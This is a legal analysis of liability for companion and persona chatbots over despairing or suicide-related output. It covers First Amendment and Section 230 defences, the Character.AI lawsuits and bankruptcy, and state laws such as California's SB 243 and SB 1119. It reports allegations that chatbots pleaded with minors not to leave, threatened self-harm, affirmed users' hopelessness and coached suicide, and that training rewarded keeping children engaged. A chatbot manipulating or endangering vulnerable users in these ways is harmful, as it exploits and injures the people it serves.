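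Goldman is probably right that a chatbot's sentences are speech in the everyday sense, but that does not make every decision behind them immune from liability. A publisher's books are speech too, and the publisher can still be liable if a bookshelf falls on a customer. It is difficult to decide which parts of a chatbot should be treated like the shelf rather than the books.

### Is a despairing character an idea or a design?

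Suppose two chatbots play a disgraced knight. The first uses a fixed set of gloomy lines that a game writer wrote and every player sees. The second uses a model that a company trained to produce whatever replies keep users in the chat. When a girl playing the knight's squire says goodnight to the second bot, the knight pleads with her to stay and hints that he may hurt himself.

A lawsuit over the first knight targets the idea he expresses, that life is hopeless, and the only remedy is for him to say something else. A person chose his words, as Osbourne chose his lyrics, so First Amendment protection is strong and the older cases apply almost directly.

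The second family can instead complain that the company rewarded its model for stopping children from leaving and never checked what the model learned. This claim is stronger under Barrett's approach, because perhaps nobody at the company decided that the knight should plead. The remedy also threatens free speech less, because the company could change the training goal, or stop using minors' replies as a measure of success, without banning gloomy characters.

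Only the first claim depends on the bot's mood. If the scripted knight were cheerful, the first lawsuit would have no basis. If the trained knight begged a child to stay because they were having such fun, her family could still object that he kept her awake until three every morning. The defect would be the same, although the harm might be less serious.

Most kinds of despairing output can support either sort of claim, depending on what the family chooses to attack:

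| What the bot does | A claim about an idea | A claim about a design |
|---|---|---|
| Voices its own hopelessness | The knight's view of life is too bleak | The app offered him to children without checking their age |
| Threatens to harm itself if the user leaves | The knight should never plead | Training rewarded replies that kept children in the chat |
| Agrees with the user's hopelessness | The knight was wrong about her future | Training favoured agreement and nobody tested it with distressed users |
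| Encourages the user to die | The message was wicked | The app could not break character after a user said she was suicidal |
| Makes suicide look like an answer in a story | The ending romanticises death | The app had no setting to keep the subject from minors |

Goldman thinks this distinction is an illusion. He argues that no one can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design is itself part of a developer's expression. Google made a related argument in May 2026, when it asked a judge to dismiss a lawsuit over the suicide of a man who had used its Gemini chatbot. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), Google said the complaint listed design flaws but its claims were really about the chatbot's output.

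They have a point about causation. The second family can describe the training goal without quoting any messages, but to connect it to their daughter's injury they will have to show what the knight said to her. The Florida judge answered that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". That reasoning is too broad, because every message an app sends is possible only because of how someone designed the app. It would let a lawyer turn any objection to an idea into a design claim, and the exception for ideas would mean little.

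A narrower rule would be more convincing. A design should count as defective only if it raises the risk of harm across many characters and opinions, and the messages should be used as evidence that the child was exposed to the defect. Training that rewards pleading would be a defect under this rule, but a bleak character definition alone would not.

Goldman also argued that an app can't be defective for failing to check ages, because the First Amendment barred the government from requiring such checks online. That was a reasonable reading when he wrote, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The decision concerned sexual material, so it helps a family that complains about sexual chats more than one that complains about a chatbot playing a melancholy knight.

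A family would need the company's records to prove a training defect, because outsiders can't see how Character.AI trains its models. The family can usually demand those records only if its case survives a motion to dismiss, so the ruling on that motion can matter a great deal to both sides.

### Does Section 230 cover a character's replies?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, shields companies from liability over comments, ads, pictures and videos on their platforms, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). Someone defamed in a Facebook comment can usually sue the commenter but not Facebook. The Florida judge did not discuss Section 230 in her order, and no appeals court seems to have decided whether the law covers a chatbot's replies.

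Section 230 protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provided. The statute treats anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information as a provider of it. When a persona chatbot answers a teenager, the company's model generates the answer, and no other person wrote it. On the statute's plain wording, the company seems at least partly responsible for creating the answer, so Section 230 probably does not protect it.

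A company would be making a weak argument if it replied that its model only recombines what other people wrote, or that the user's own messages drew out the answer. A journalist who relies on other people's writing is still responsible for a new article, and asking a question does not make someone the author of the answer.

Characters written by users are harder to classify, because one character can contain both the user's text and text generated by the company's model. Suppose a user creates a knight and writes its public description and a greeting that invites readers to die. The app displays that greeting word for word, much as a social network displays a post, so Section 230 would probably protect the company from a claim based on it. The company's model then generates the knight's later replies, using the user's definition of the character. Garcia alleged that such characters depend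 mainly on the company's programming and training data. If a jury agreed, the company would probably not count as a mere host of those replies, despite the user's contribution.

The two main defences also conflict. If a company says that a character's replies are its own expression, plaintiffs can respond that it is not hosting anyone else's, but if it attributes the replies to users, it weakens its claim to be the speaker. An argument based on users' right to listen avoids this choice, which may be one reason the defendants preferred it.

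Section 230 may also not block claims about a platform's own design. Kentucky sued TikTok, alleging that the company had designed features to make children use the app compulsively. The Scott County Circuit Court rejected TikTok's defences under Section 230 and the First Amendment (State AG Report, *TikTok Can't Scroll Past Kentucky's Lawsuit*). It reasoned that the state's theory "does not depend upon the contents of any particular video or post" (quoted in Net Influencer). A California judge reached a similar tentative conclusion about TikTok in February 2026.

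Kentucky is also suing Character.AI, but its complaint in that case quotes many harmful messages, so the state will find it harder to argue that their contents don't matter. It may not need that argument to get past Section 230, though, because Character.AI's own model wrote the characters' replies, while TikTok's videos came from its users.

### Rulings since the Florida order

The parties settled *Garcia* in January 2026, so Judge Conway never revisited her provisional rulings with evidence before her. Lawyers still use the order. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) presents it as a sign that courts are beginning to examine the design of chatbots as they had already examined that of social media. But a trial judge's order does not bind other courts, and the law on duty of care varies by state.

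Later decisions about social media have helped families bringing design claims, although companies are contesting them. Meta and Google lost a landmark verdict in Los Angeles over harm to a young woman's mental health. Meta then asked the judge to overturn it under Section 230, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content rather than to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

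In August 2026, a federal judge refused for a second time to block a California law that restricts algorithmic feeds for children. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports the judge's view that algorithms that predict what will interest a user are not protected speech. The scoring model Chai used to choose among four draft replies is similar, since it predicted whether the user would respond. The comparison is imperfect because a feed ranks existing posts, while Chai's system helped decide what its own character would say.

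A defamation case suggests that courts may also hold companies directly responsible for what their chatbots say. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue a lawsuit alleging that Google's Bard chatbot had falsely accused him of serious crimes. She acknowledged that the case might eventually raise new questions about AI but decided the motion on ordinary defamation principles, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Her ruling is as preliminary as the Florida one. It also offers little direct help to a family in a suicide case, because defamation concerns false statements that damage someone's reputation, and telling a teenager that "nothing will ever change" does not do that.

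The main questions in the chatbot cases involving deaths are still open. In April 2026, a federal judge declined to make a wrongful-death lawsuit against OpenAI wait for related cases in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge did not decide whether OpenAI owed a duty or whether ChatGPT is a product. By October, a widow was contesting OpenAI's free-speech defence in a separate federal case over a mass shooting, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes a group of families who were also suing the company in San Francisco in December. All of these cases concern a general assistant, so even a clear ruling would still leave room to argue about a character written to be sad.

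## What have the lawsuits against companion apps established so far?

The lawsuits have established little law so far. Families who blamed Character.AI for a child's death or injury settled before trial, and no chatbot lawsuit over a suicide appears to have reached a verdict. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, which makes it harder for anyone else to collect money from it. States are still suing chatbot companies, largely for misleading parents, which doesn't require proving that a bot caused a death. Readers in the United States who find this subject distressing can call or text 988.

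### The family lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Families in Texas sued that December, Juliana Peralta's parents sued in Colorado in September 2025, and another family sued in New York. Between them, the families alleged that the app gave children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

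Garcia's main claims were negligence and strict product liability. The defendants raised a free-speech defence, but Judge Conway let most of the case continue, which exposed them to demands for internal records and eventually a trial. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle on secret terms. CNN counts five settled cases, including Garcia's.

News reports disagree about when Garcia's case ended. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed it right after the agreement but gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) dates the settlement and dismissal to October 2026 and links to a court document. The parties probably agreed to settle in January and took until the autumn to complete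 the settlement. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) mistakenly dates the settlement to 2025.

The families had good reasons to settle, since a trial would have examined their children's private lives and they might have lost on causation or free speech. But a settlement binds only those who sign it. Because the amounts are secret, other developers can't learn from these cases how much they might have to pay if they leave a suicidal teenager talking to a character that agrees with her. The public also lost the chance to see trial evidence about how the company trained its models.

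The lawsuits may still have made Character.AI safer. CNN reports that after families began suing, the company added messages directing users to mental health resources and closed open-ended chat to minors. Senators and state attorneys general were also pressing the company, so the changes can't be credited to the lawsuits alone.

Some critics oppose applying strict liability to AI. JURIST quotes John McGinnis, a law professor, who argues that judges can see the harm in front of them but not the benefits that AI brings elsewhere, so strict liability could discourage useful systems. That worry is reasonable for software that helps doctors or engineers, but it is weaker for an app that offered role-play to 14-year-olds, where a few safeguards would have reduced the benefits only slightly. The settlements did not resolve whether strict liability should apply to AI.

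### Kentucky's claims

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. The state relies mainly on consumer-protection and privacy law. It alleges that the company told parents the app was safe and suitable for minors, and failed to disclose that characters could assure children they were real. It seeks a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits.

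Consumer-protection laws generally forbid deception and unfairness. A company deceives customers if it misleads them, by statement or omission, about something that would matter to an ordinary customer's decision. Federal regulators consider a practice unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Kentucky's statute is narrower and defines "unfair" as unconscionable.

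Suppose a developer lists its app as suitable for 12-year-olds, while its own tests show that the app's disgraced knight character agrees with users who feel hopeless. To prove deception, a state would show what the developer claimed, what it knew and why the claim would matter to a parent. The state would not need to find a child who had died or prove, as a bereaved family must, that the knight contributed to the death.

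A deception claim also avoids much of the free-speech dispute, because it concerns the company's own advertising, and the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. Horwitz reports that Kentucky also alleges the products are defective, so the state can't avoid the dispute entirely.

Kentucky law allows a penalty of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation. If a judge counted one violation for each of 10,000 misled users, the maximum would be $20 million. It could be far higher if the judge counted every misleading message. Lawyers in such cases argue at length about what to count.

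But if Kentucky won on deception alone, that would show that the company misled parents, not that despairing output harmed anyone. A developer could comply by describing its app honestly, without changing the knight. Any money would go to the state rather than to families. The unfairness claim is more useful for changing what characters say, because it challenges the practice itself, but it is harder to prove in Kentucky.

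According to Jones, Kentucky alleges in its privacy claims that the company collected data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. It also alleges that the company used what minors disclosed about their feelings to improve its model and concealed that use. The company's documentation confirms that it trains models on users' interactions, but does not establish whether it hid this from parents or broke the law.

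### Other states follow

Pennsylvania took a different approach on 1 May 2026, when it asked a state court to stop Character.AI from practising medicine without a licence. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) points out that the state's Medical Practice Act allows such an order without proof that anyone was injured. This approach suits complaints about characters that pose as psychiatrists, but it would do nothing about a character, such as a knight, that never claims to be a doctor.

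The Bloomberg Government article predicted that other states would copy Kentucky. The lawyers who wrote it advise companies on such investigations, so they had a commercial reason to warn of more, but their prediction has partly come true. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effect on children, seeking penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

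### What bankruptcy does to these cases

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, five days after Kentucky publicly filed its full complaint. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company admitted in court filings that its business was unsustainable even without its legal costs, so the bankruptcy does not show that the lawsuits destroyed the company.

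A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most private lawsuits against the company. A mother who wanted to sue Character.AI in November 2026 would ordinarily have to submit a claim in the bankruptcy instead, or ask the judge for permission to sue outside it. The halt prevents one creditor from taking everything before the others can make their claims.

States have more freedom because the halt does not stop a government from enforcing laws that protect public safety and consumers. Kentucky can generally still seek an injunction and ask a court to set a penalty. But because it can't collect the penalty outside the bankruptcy, and penalties rank behind ordinary debts if the company is liquidated under Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy code, the injunction may now be worth more to the state than the money.

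Bankruptcy deadlines are especially hard on children. Many states let a person injured in childhood wait until adulthood to sue, but a bankruptcy court sets a deadline for all claims. A 15-year-old who hasn't told her parents about her chats is unlikely to know about it. Courts sometimes appoint someone to represent people whose claims have not yet surfaced, which would make sense here.

### The auction

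The company's main asset was an app full of private conversations, and attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia intervened two days after the filing. Their investigation had already found potential consumer-protection and privacy violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General. They set nine conditions for any sale. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract for buyers omitted all nine.

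Disney made the opening offer for part of Character.AI's business, bidding $20 million for a licence to some of its technology. For the app itself, Character.AI chose an opening bidder called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had been formed the day before. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, secret until the judge required disclosure.

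By late November the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia. According to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, it objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data. The records included the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) likewise reports that the bidder's contract ended promises about users' privacy once the sale closed. At the states' urging, the court had ordered the appointment of an independent ombudsman to examine the privacy risks.

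Character.ai's bankruptcy auction had two winners. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's statement of 2 December, reports that Smirks and Pangs won the app, brand and AI models with a bid worth over $32 million. Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence and some of the company's legal claims for $20 million. Neither sale is final. The judge is due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to complete both sales around the end of the month.

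The states seem to have won an important promise. The company said in a statement that it will not transfer any account belonging to a user under 18, or any data from one, to Smirks and Pangs. But some children gave a false birthdate to get into the app, and the company can exclude only the accounts it knows or suspects are theirs. If a 14-year-old registered as 21, her chats may now belong to an investment firm's company.

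The buyer will also get the models, and deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model has learned from them. The states also asked the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive data. Jones notes that the Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to destroy models before, including in a 2022 case over data from children under 13 who used a weight-loss programme. It is not known whether the Delaware judge will go that far.

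If the company deletes minors' accounts after the sale, it will protect the privacy of most of those children but may destroy the chat logs that a few families need to prove what a character said. A sensible order would require an independent party to keep the logs under seal until the deadline for claims has passed.

### What is a duty worth if the company can't pay?

Even if a court held that Character.AI had owed a child a duty of care, her family would have to share what remained with the other creditors. The two winning bids total a little over $52 million, and some of that is not cash. If $25 million were left after the lawyers and lenders were paid, and ordinary creditors were owed $250 million (both figures are invented), each creditor would receive ten cents on the dollar. A family awarded $10 million would then get $1 million. A family still waiting for settlement money when the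 company filed for bankruptcy could have its payment reduced in the same proportion.

Liability insurance may improve on that, since judges often let injured people pursue a bankrupt company's insurer. Otherwise a family has to find another defendant:

- **The founders.** Running a company does not protect people from liability for their own carelessness, and Garcia sued both founders personally. A family would have to show what each of them did, such as approving the app's release to children despite a warning. Both left for Google in 2024, so they are poor targets for anything the app did later.
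- **The investors.** Shareholders normally risk only what they put in. A family would need evidence that an investor took part in the wrongdoing, and funding the company is not enough.
- **Google.** It can easily pay, and a halt on lawsuits against a bankrupt company does not usually protect other defendants. That makes the Florida ruling that let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker more valuable than it looked in 2025. Google told Reuters, however, that it played no role in developing Character.AI's products.
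- **The buyer.** Character.AI is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer of a business on those terms usually doesn't inherit lawsuits over what the seller did, though courts have made exceptions for people who had no proper notice of the sale.

Harrison Dupré reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in the 2024 deal. Bankruptcy law also sometimes lets creditors recover money that a company paid out before it failed. They would have to show, for instance, that the company received too little in return and that the payment left it insolvent. The federal limit is two years, which narrowly excludes a deal made by September 2024, but many state laws allow four. No public information shows whether payments from that deal would meet the test.

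The new owner is still responsible for its own conduct. If Smirks and Pangs runs the same knight on the same model and a girl is hurt in 2027, her family can sue it directly. Smirks and Pangs would also struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, because it bought the app from a company that had settled five such cases. In its statement on the auction, Character.AI says that the buyer is committed to maintaining high safety standards. If this public promise proves false, a state could treat it as deception.

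The duty still matters to future users, but it does much less for people the app has already harmed. A law requiring developers to carry insurance would help more than another ruling that they owe a duty, because a family could then collect even after the company had gone out of business.

### Lawsuits over general assistants

Most of the newer cases concern assistants. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that helped bring the first cases against Character.AI, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco. The claims include product liability and negligence. The group expects the lawsuits to join similar cases that one California court is handling together.

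One lawsuit is on behalf of a 15-year-old boy who died by suicide. His family alleges that ChatGPT, without his asking, drew him into months of philosophical conversation that presented life as hopeless and death as an answer. If so, the bot raised despair first, which the published tests were not designed to detect. This remains an allegation in a press release by the family's lawyers. They also emphasise that he had no history of mental illness, but that can't establish that a chatbot was the sole cause of his death, since suicide rarely has a single cause.

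In November, Google had a North Carolina couple's lawsuit moved to a federal court in California. The couple allege that their 13-year-old daughter used Gemini on a school-issued laptop, and that it drew her into an obsession and coached her in planning suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. If Google supplied Gemini for use in schools, it can hardly argue that it did not expect children to use it. The school's part in choosing the software could make it harder to assign blame.

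These families have some advantages over those who sue persona apps. OpenAI can't easily argue that a user created a gloomy knight character and got what they asked for, and it has a weaker argument that the output is part of a work of fiction. But a persona app is designed to make a character feel like a real person, which gives families who sue over one a clearer design to attack. OpenAI and Google can pay whatever a jury awards, but they can also afford to appeal.

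### Decided, settled and alleged

The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google concerned social media, not a chatbot. The table covers the cases against Character.AI and the newest ones against other companies.

| Case | What a court has decided | What is settled or only alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia, federal court in Florida | Most claims could continue past an early motion; nothing about what caused the death | Settled on secret terms |
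| Other families in Texas, Colorado and New York | No finding that the app caused harm | Settled on secret terms |
| Kentucky v. Character.AI | No known finding of deception or unfairness | Alleged |
| Pennsylvania v. Character.AI, state court | No known finding of unlicensed practice | Alleged |
| Character.AI's bankruptcy, federal court in Delaware | Rules for the auction | Both sales still need the judge's approval |
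| Three lawsuits of October 2026 against OpenAI, state court in California | Nothing yet on the claims | Alleged |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Nothing yet on the claims | Alleged |
| North Carolina couple v. Google, federal court in California | Nothing yet on the claims | Alleged |

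## What do statutes and regulators now require?

Lawmakers have acted faster than the courts. Eleven American states now regulate companion chatbots, a legal category that includes most persona chatbots, and all eleven require companies to direct suicidal users to help. Far fewer regulate what a character itself says about life and death. California does, but its wording is hard to apply to fiction. A clearer California rule for children takes effect in July 2027. Congress does not appear to have passed any law on the subject. Readers in the United States who find this subject distressing can call or text 988.

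### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A persona chatbot easily fits this definition. A general assistant may fit too, because the definition depends on what the system can do rather than how the company sells it.

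The statute exempts customer-service and other business bots, and simple voice-activated speakers. It also exempts video game characters, but only if they can't discuss anything unrelated to the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct even as part of it. A disgraced knight in a fantasy game would lose the exemption if a player could get him to talk about self-harm.

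The main duty falls on the "operator", the company that makes the platform available in California. The operator must not let a chatbot talk to anyone unless the company has a protocol to stop the bot from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish details of it online.

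On its face, this requirement covers the chatbot's own words, and the crisis referral is only one thing the protocol must include. The reporting rules support that reading, since companies must describe their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". An earlier draft, described in the California Legislature's *SB 243*, a committee analysis, dealt with suicidal thoughts that a user expressed to the chatbot. The change of wording suggests lawmakers meant to widen the duty.

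However, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, describes SB 243's protocols as covering suicidal thoughts "expressed by users". That summary carries less weight than the statute's text, but a company could cite it to argue that a crisis pop-up is enough.

If companies take the reporting rule literally, they may stop their bots from asking a question that suicide-prevention experts recommend. A bot that breaks character to ask a girl whether she is having thoughts of suicide is also giving a "response about suicidal ideation". The rule only requires companies to report their protocols, so it doesn't forbid the question outright, but a cautious lawyer might still tell a developer to remove it.

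SB 243 also sets no standard for how well a protocol must work. A company must have one, but it may comply even if its protocol misses most despairing output. The closest thing to a quality standard is a requirement to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation.

Three further duties apply only when the company knows a user is a minor. It must tell the user that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. None of these duties addresses hopelessness, and they don't protect a 14-year-old who registered as 21 unless the company learns her age.

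From 1 July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued, and the office will publish the data. An earlier draft of the law would also have made them count how often a chatbot brought up suicide with a user. That count would have been a first step towards measuring how often a character expresses despair before the user does, which is the largest gap in the research. The number of referrals is much harder to interpret because it rises when more users are in distress, when detection improves and when a filter reacts to harmless messages.

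Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The fixed sum could help users who suffered a lesser injury and could never prove that a chatbot caused a suicide attempt. But the statute doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a company ran 300 chats with a user while it had no protocol, a court might award $1,000 or $300,000.

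### A stricter California law for children

Newsom vetoed a tougher bill in 2025. In a message quoted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he called the interactions it targeted abhorrent but said he wanted an approach that did not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". On 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, supported it.

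Most of the duties in SB 1119 start on 1 July 2027. According to GovBuddy's text (*SB 1119*, 2026), a company that lets children use a companion chatbot will need a protocol to reduce any material risk of the bot itself sending a child a message that "promotes suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the bot from encouraging a child to self-harm or think about suicide.

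A rule against discouraging breaks would cover a character that threatens to harm itself if a child logs off. It is less certain whether a character promotes suicidal ideation by telling a child who thinks nothing will ever change, "You're right. It won't." A court would probably consider whether the child had mentioned wanting to die.

A character that despairs about its own life may violate a ban on claiming that the chatbot is "capable of emotion". Read literally, the ban would stop a chatbot playing a knight from telling a child that he still has bad nights, even in a story about recovery. A more sensible reading is that the chatbot must not seriously claim to have feelings. That would still have mattered in the case of Sewell Setzer, a boy who asked a character not to hurt herself.

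Default settings will limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. They will also turn off memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over, and only a parent will be able to change them. The memory rule could keep one hopeless chat from shaping later ones, while an exception for safety information lets the company remember that a child was suicidal.

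If a company decides that a child is in credible and imminent danger, the text requires it to either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or make it easy for the child to connect directly with a crisis line. The company should not notify the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. Companies therefore have more choice than Lecher suggests in writing that they will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

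After such an alert, or after learning that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, the company must keep the relevant chats for at least three years. Families in future cases should therefore have the kind of evidence that may be destroyed in the Character.AI bankruptcy.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, but the law sets no minimum award, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

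The law requires independent safety audits, with the first due by 2029. One weakness is that companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. Judging by the bids in its bankruptcy auction, Character.AI has revenue far below that threshold, so the best-known persona app may escape audits for years. Industry groups had argued that the bill was too burdensome for small companies, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119*, but a small company can run a very popular character.

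The other weakness is a gap in the protections for known minors, which looks like a drafting mistake. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards these users, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). The deletion has no delayed starting date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the replacement duties. Unless another statute fills the gap, companies will not have to send known minors break reminders in the first half of 2027. The suicide protocol for all users will remain in force.

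### What other states regulate

New York's law took effect first, on 5 November 2025, according to Davis Polk's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* (2025). It requires reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation "expressed by a user to the AI companion", in the words of Counsel Stack's *New York § 1701* (2026). The duty does not arise if a chatbot playing a knight answers a cheerful 15-year-old's "good morning" by saying that life is pointless, because the user has expressed no suicidal ideation.

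Eichen and Leong (2026) found in *Chatbot laws* that eleven states had chatbot laws by June 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve but names the same eleven. It reports that every law requires a protocol for referring suicidal users to help. Most also require companies to try to stop bots from encouraging minors to harm themselves. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Hawaii's legislature had sent one to its governor.

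The table compares the main state laws by what they govern.

| Law | In force | The bot's own despair | The response to a user's despair | Minors' access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | No | Yes | No |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Yes, through a protocol | Yes | No |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Yes, if it could cause suicidal thoughts | Yes | No ban; break reminders |
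| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Only encouragement or instructions | Yes | No ban; hourly AI reminders |
| California, SB 1119 | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Yes, if it promotes suicide to a child | Yes | No ban; time limits and parental controls |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Rhode Island | Varies; 1 July 2027 in Idaho and Nebraska | Mostly only encouragement of minors | Yes | Varies; some require age checks |

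Oregon's law may go furthest. The Oregon Legislature's summary of a late version of the bill describes a protocol to prevent output that could cause suicidal ideation in users. The law also bars chatbots from generating a message that "simulates emotional distress" when a minor wants to end a conversation, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). This covers a chatbot that plays a knight and pleads with a teenage user to stay, whether or not the knight mentions harming himself.

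Washington's companion chatbot bill would originally have barred content "encouraging or describing self-harm", but legislators narrowed it. The final law covers content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it, as Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains. A widow character can therefore mention a suicide in her family, which the original wording would have prevented. However, the final wording also doesn't cover a character that simply agrees with a user's hopelessness.

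Some states have passed broader bans instead. The ABA Journal reports that Texas prohibits using AI to encourage self-harm, and that New Hampshire treats a chatbot's encouragement of self-harm as child endangerment. Both bans cover the gravest kind of despairing output, but not expressions of despair that stop short of encouraging self-harm.

In June 2026, New York's legislature also passed a bill on minors' access to companion chatbots, which then still needed the governor's signature. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) describes it as a ban on companions for under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The bill's title in the New York Senate's text is narrower and refers only to prohibiting companions from using features "considered unsafe for minors". A chatbot without those features might therefore remain available to children.

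A law's definition of a companion chatbot can matter as much as the duties it imposes. *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, shows that California and Washington define companion chatbots by their capabilities, while Oregon defines them by their behavior and exempts more products. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have been trying to shape state bills to exempt some of their key products. Persona apps are unlikely to get such an exemption because they sell companionship.

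### A tragic story under California law

Suppose a 15-year-old girl who has said nothing worrying about herself asks a persona chatbot for a tragic story. The chatbot tells her about a ferryman who has lost his family and says life is not worth living. He still believes this when the story ends.

SB 243 applies to a story only if a companion chatbot tells it. A novel containing the same words is exempt because it doesn't adapt to its reader. An app that only lets a teenager choose between plot twists might also be exempt, since it may be unable to sustain a relationship. But a chatbot character that tells a teenager stories every night and remembers her birthday is almost certainly covered.

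It is harder to say whether the ferryman's line is "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", a phrase SB 243 doesn't define. A clinician who heard the line from a patient would ask about suicide, but a person can find life worthless without considering death. The statute has no exception for fiction and doesn't require the content to be about the user, so the line could count under a strict reading.

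Even so, one bleak line would not by itself break the law, because the duty is to maintain a protocol, not to block every such message. A company could adopt a protocol that allows sad characters, avoids presenting death as a solution, and checks on the user if she seems to identify with them. That would fit safe-messaging advice much better than deleting the ferryman. A company worried about lawsuits might delete him anyway, since blocking a word is easy and removes the risk of being sued over his story.

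SB 1119 works better here, because a story in which the ferryman states his despair doesn't necessarily promote suicidal ideation. If the narrator called his despair wise, or the bot told the girl that he was right about her life too, "promotes" would be a fair description. Oregon's test of what "could cause" suicidal thoughts is the hardest to apply to this story. Almost any tragedy could affect some reader that way, and research on fiction is too weak for a company to predict which ones will.

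### Free speech and vague wording

Courts generally apply stricter First Amendment review to laws that target speech because of its subject. If a court treated SB 243 as a restriction on protected speech about suicide, California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is no broader than necessary. Preventing children's deaths is clearly a compelling interest, but the state would have much more difficulty showing that a chatbot persona's expressions of despair contribute to those deaths.

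California lost such a case in 2011, when the Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on selling violent video games to minors in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, partly because studies had not shown that the games caused children to act aggressively. The evidence that suicide in fiction is contagious is open to a similar objection.

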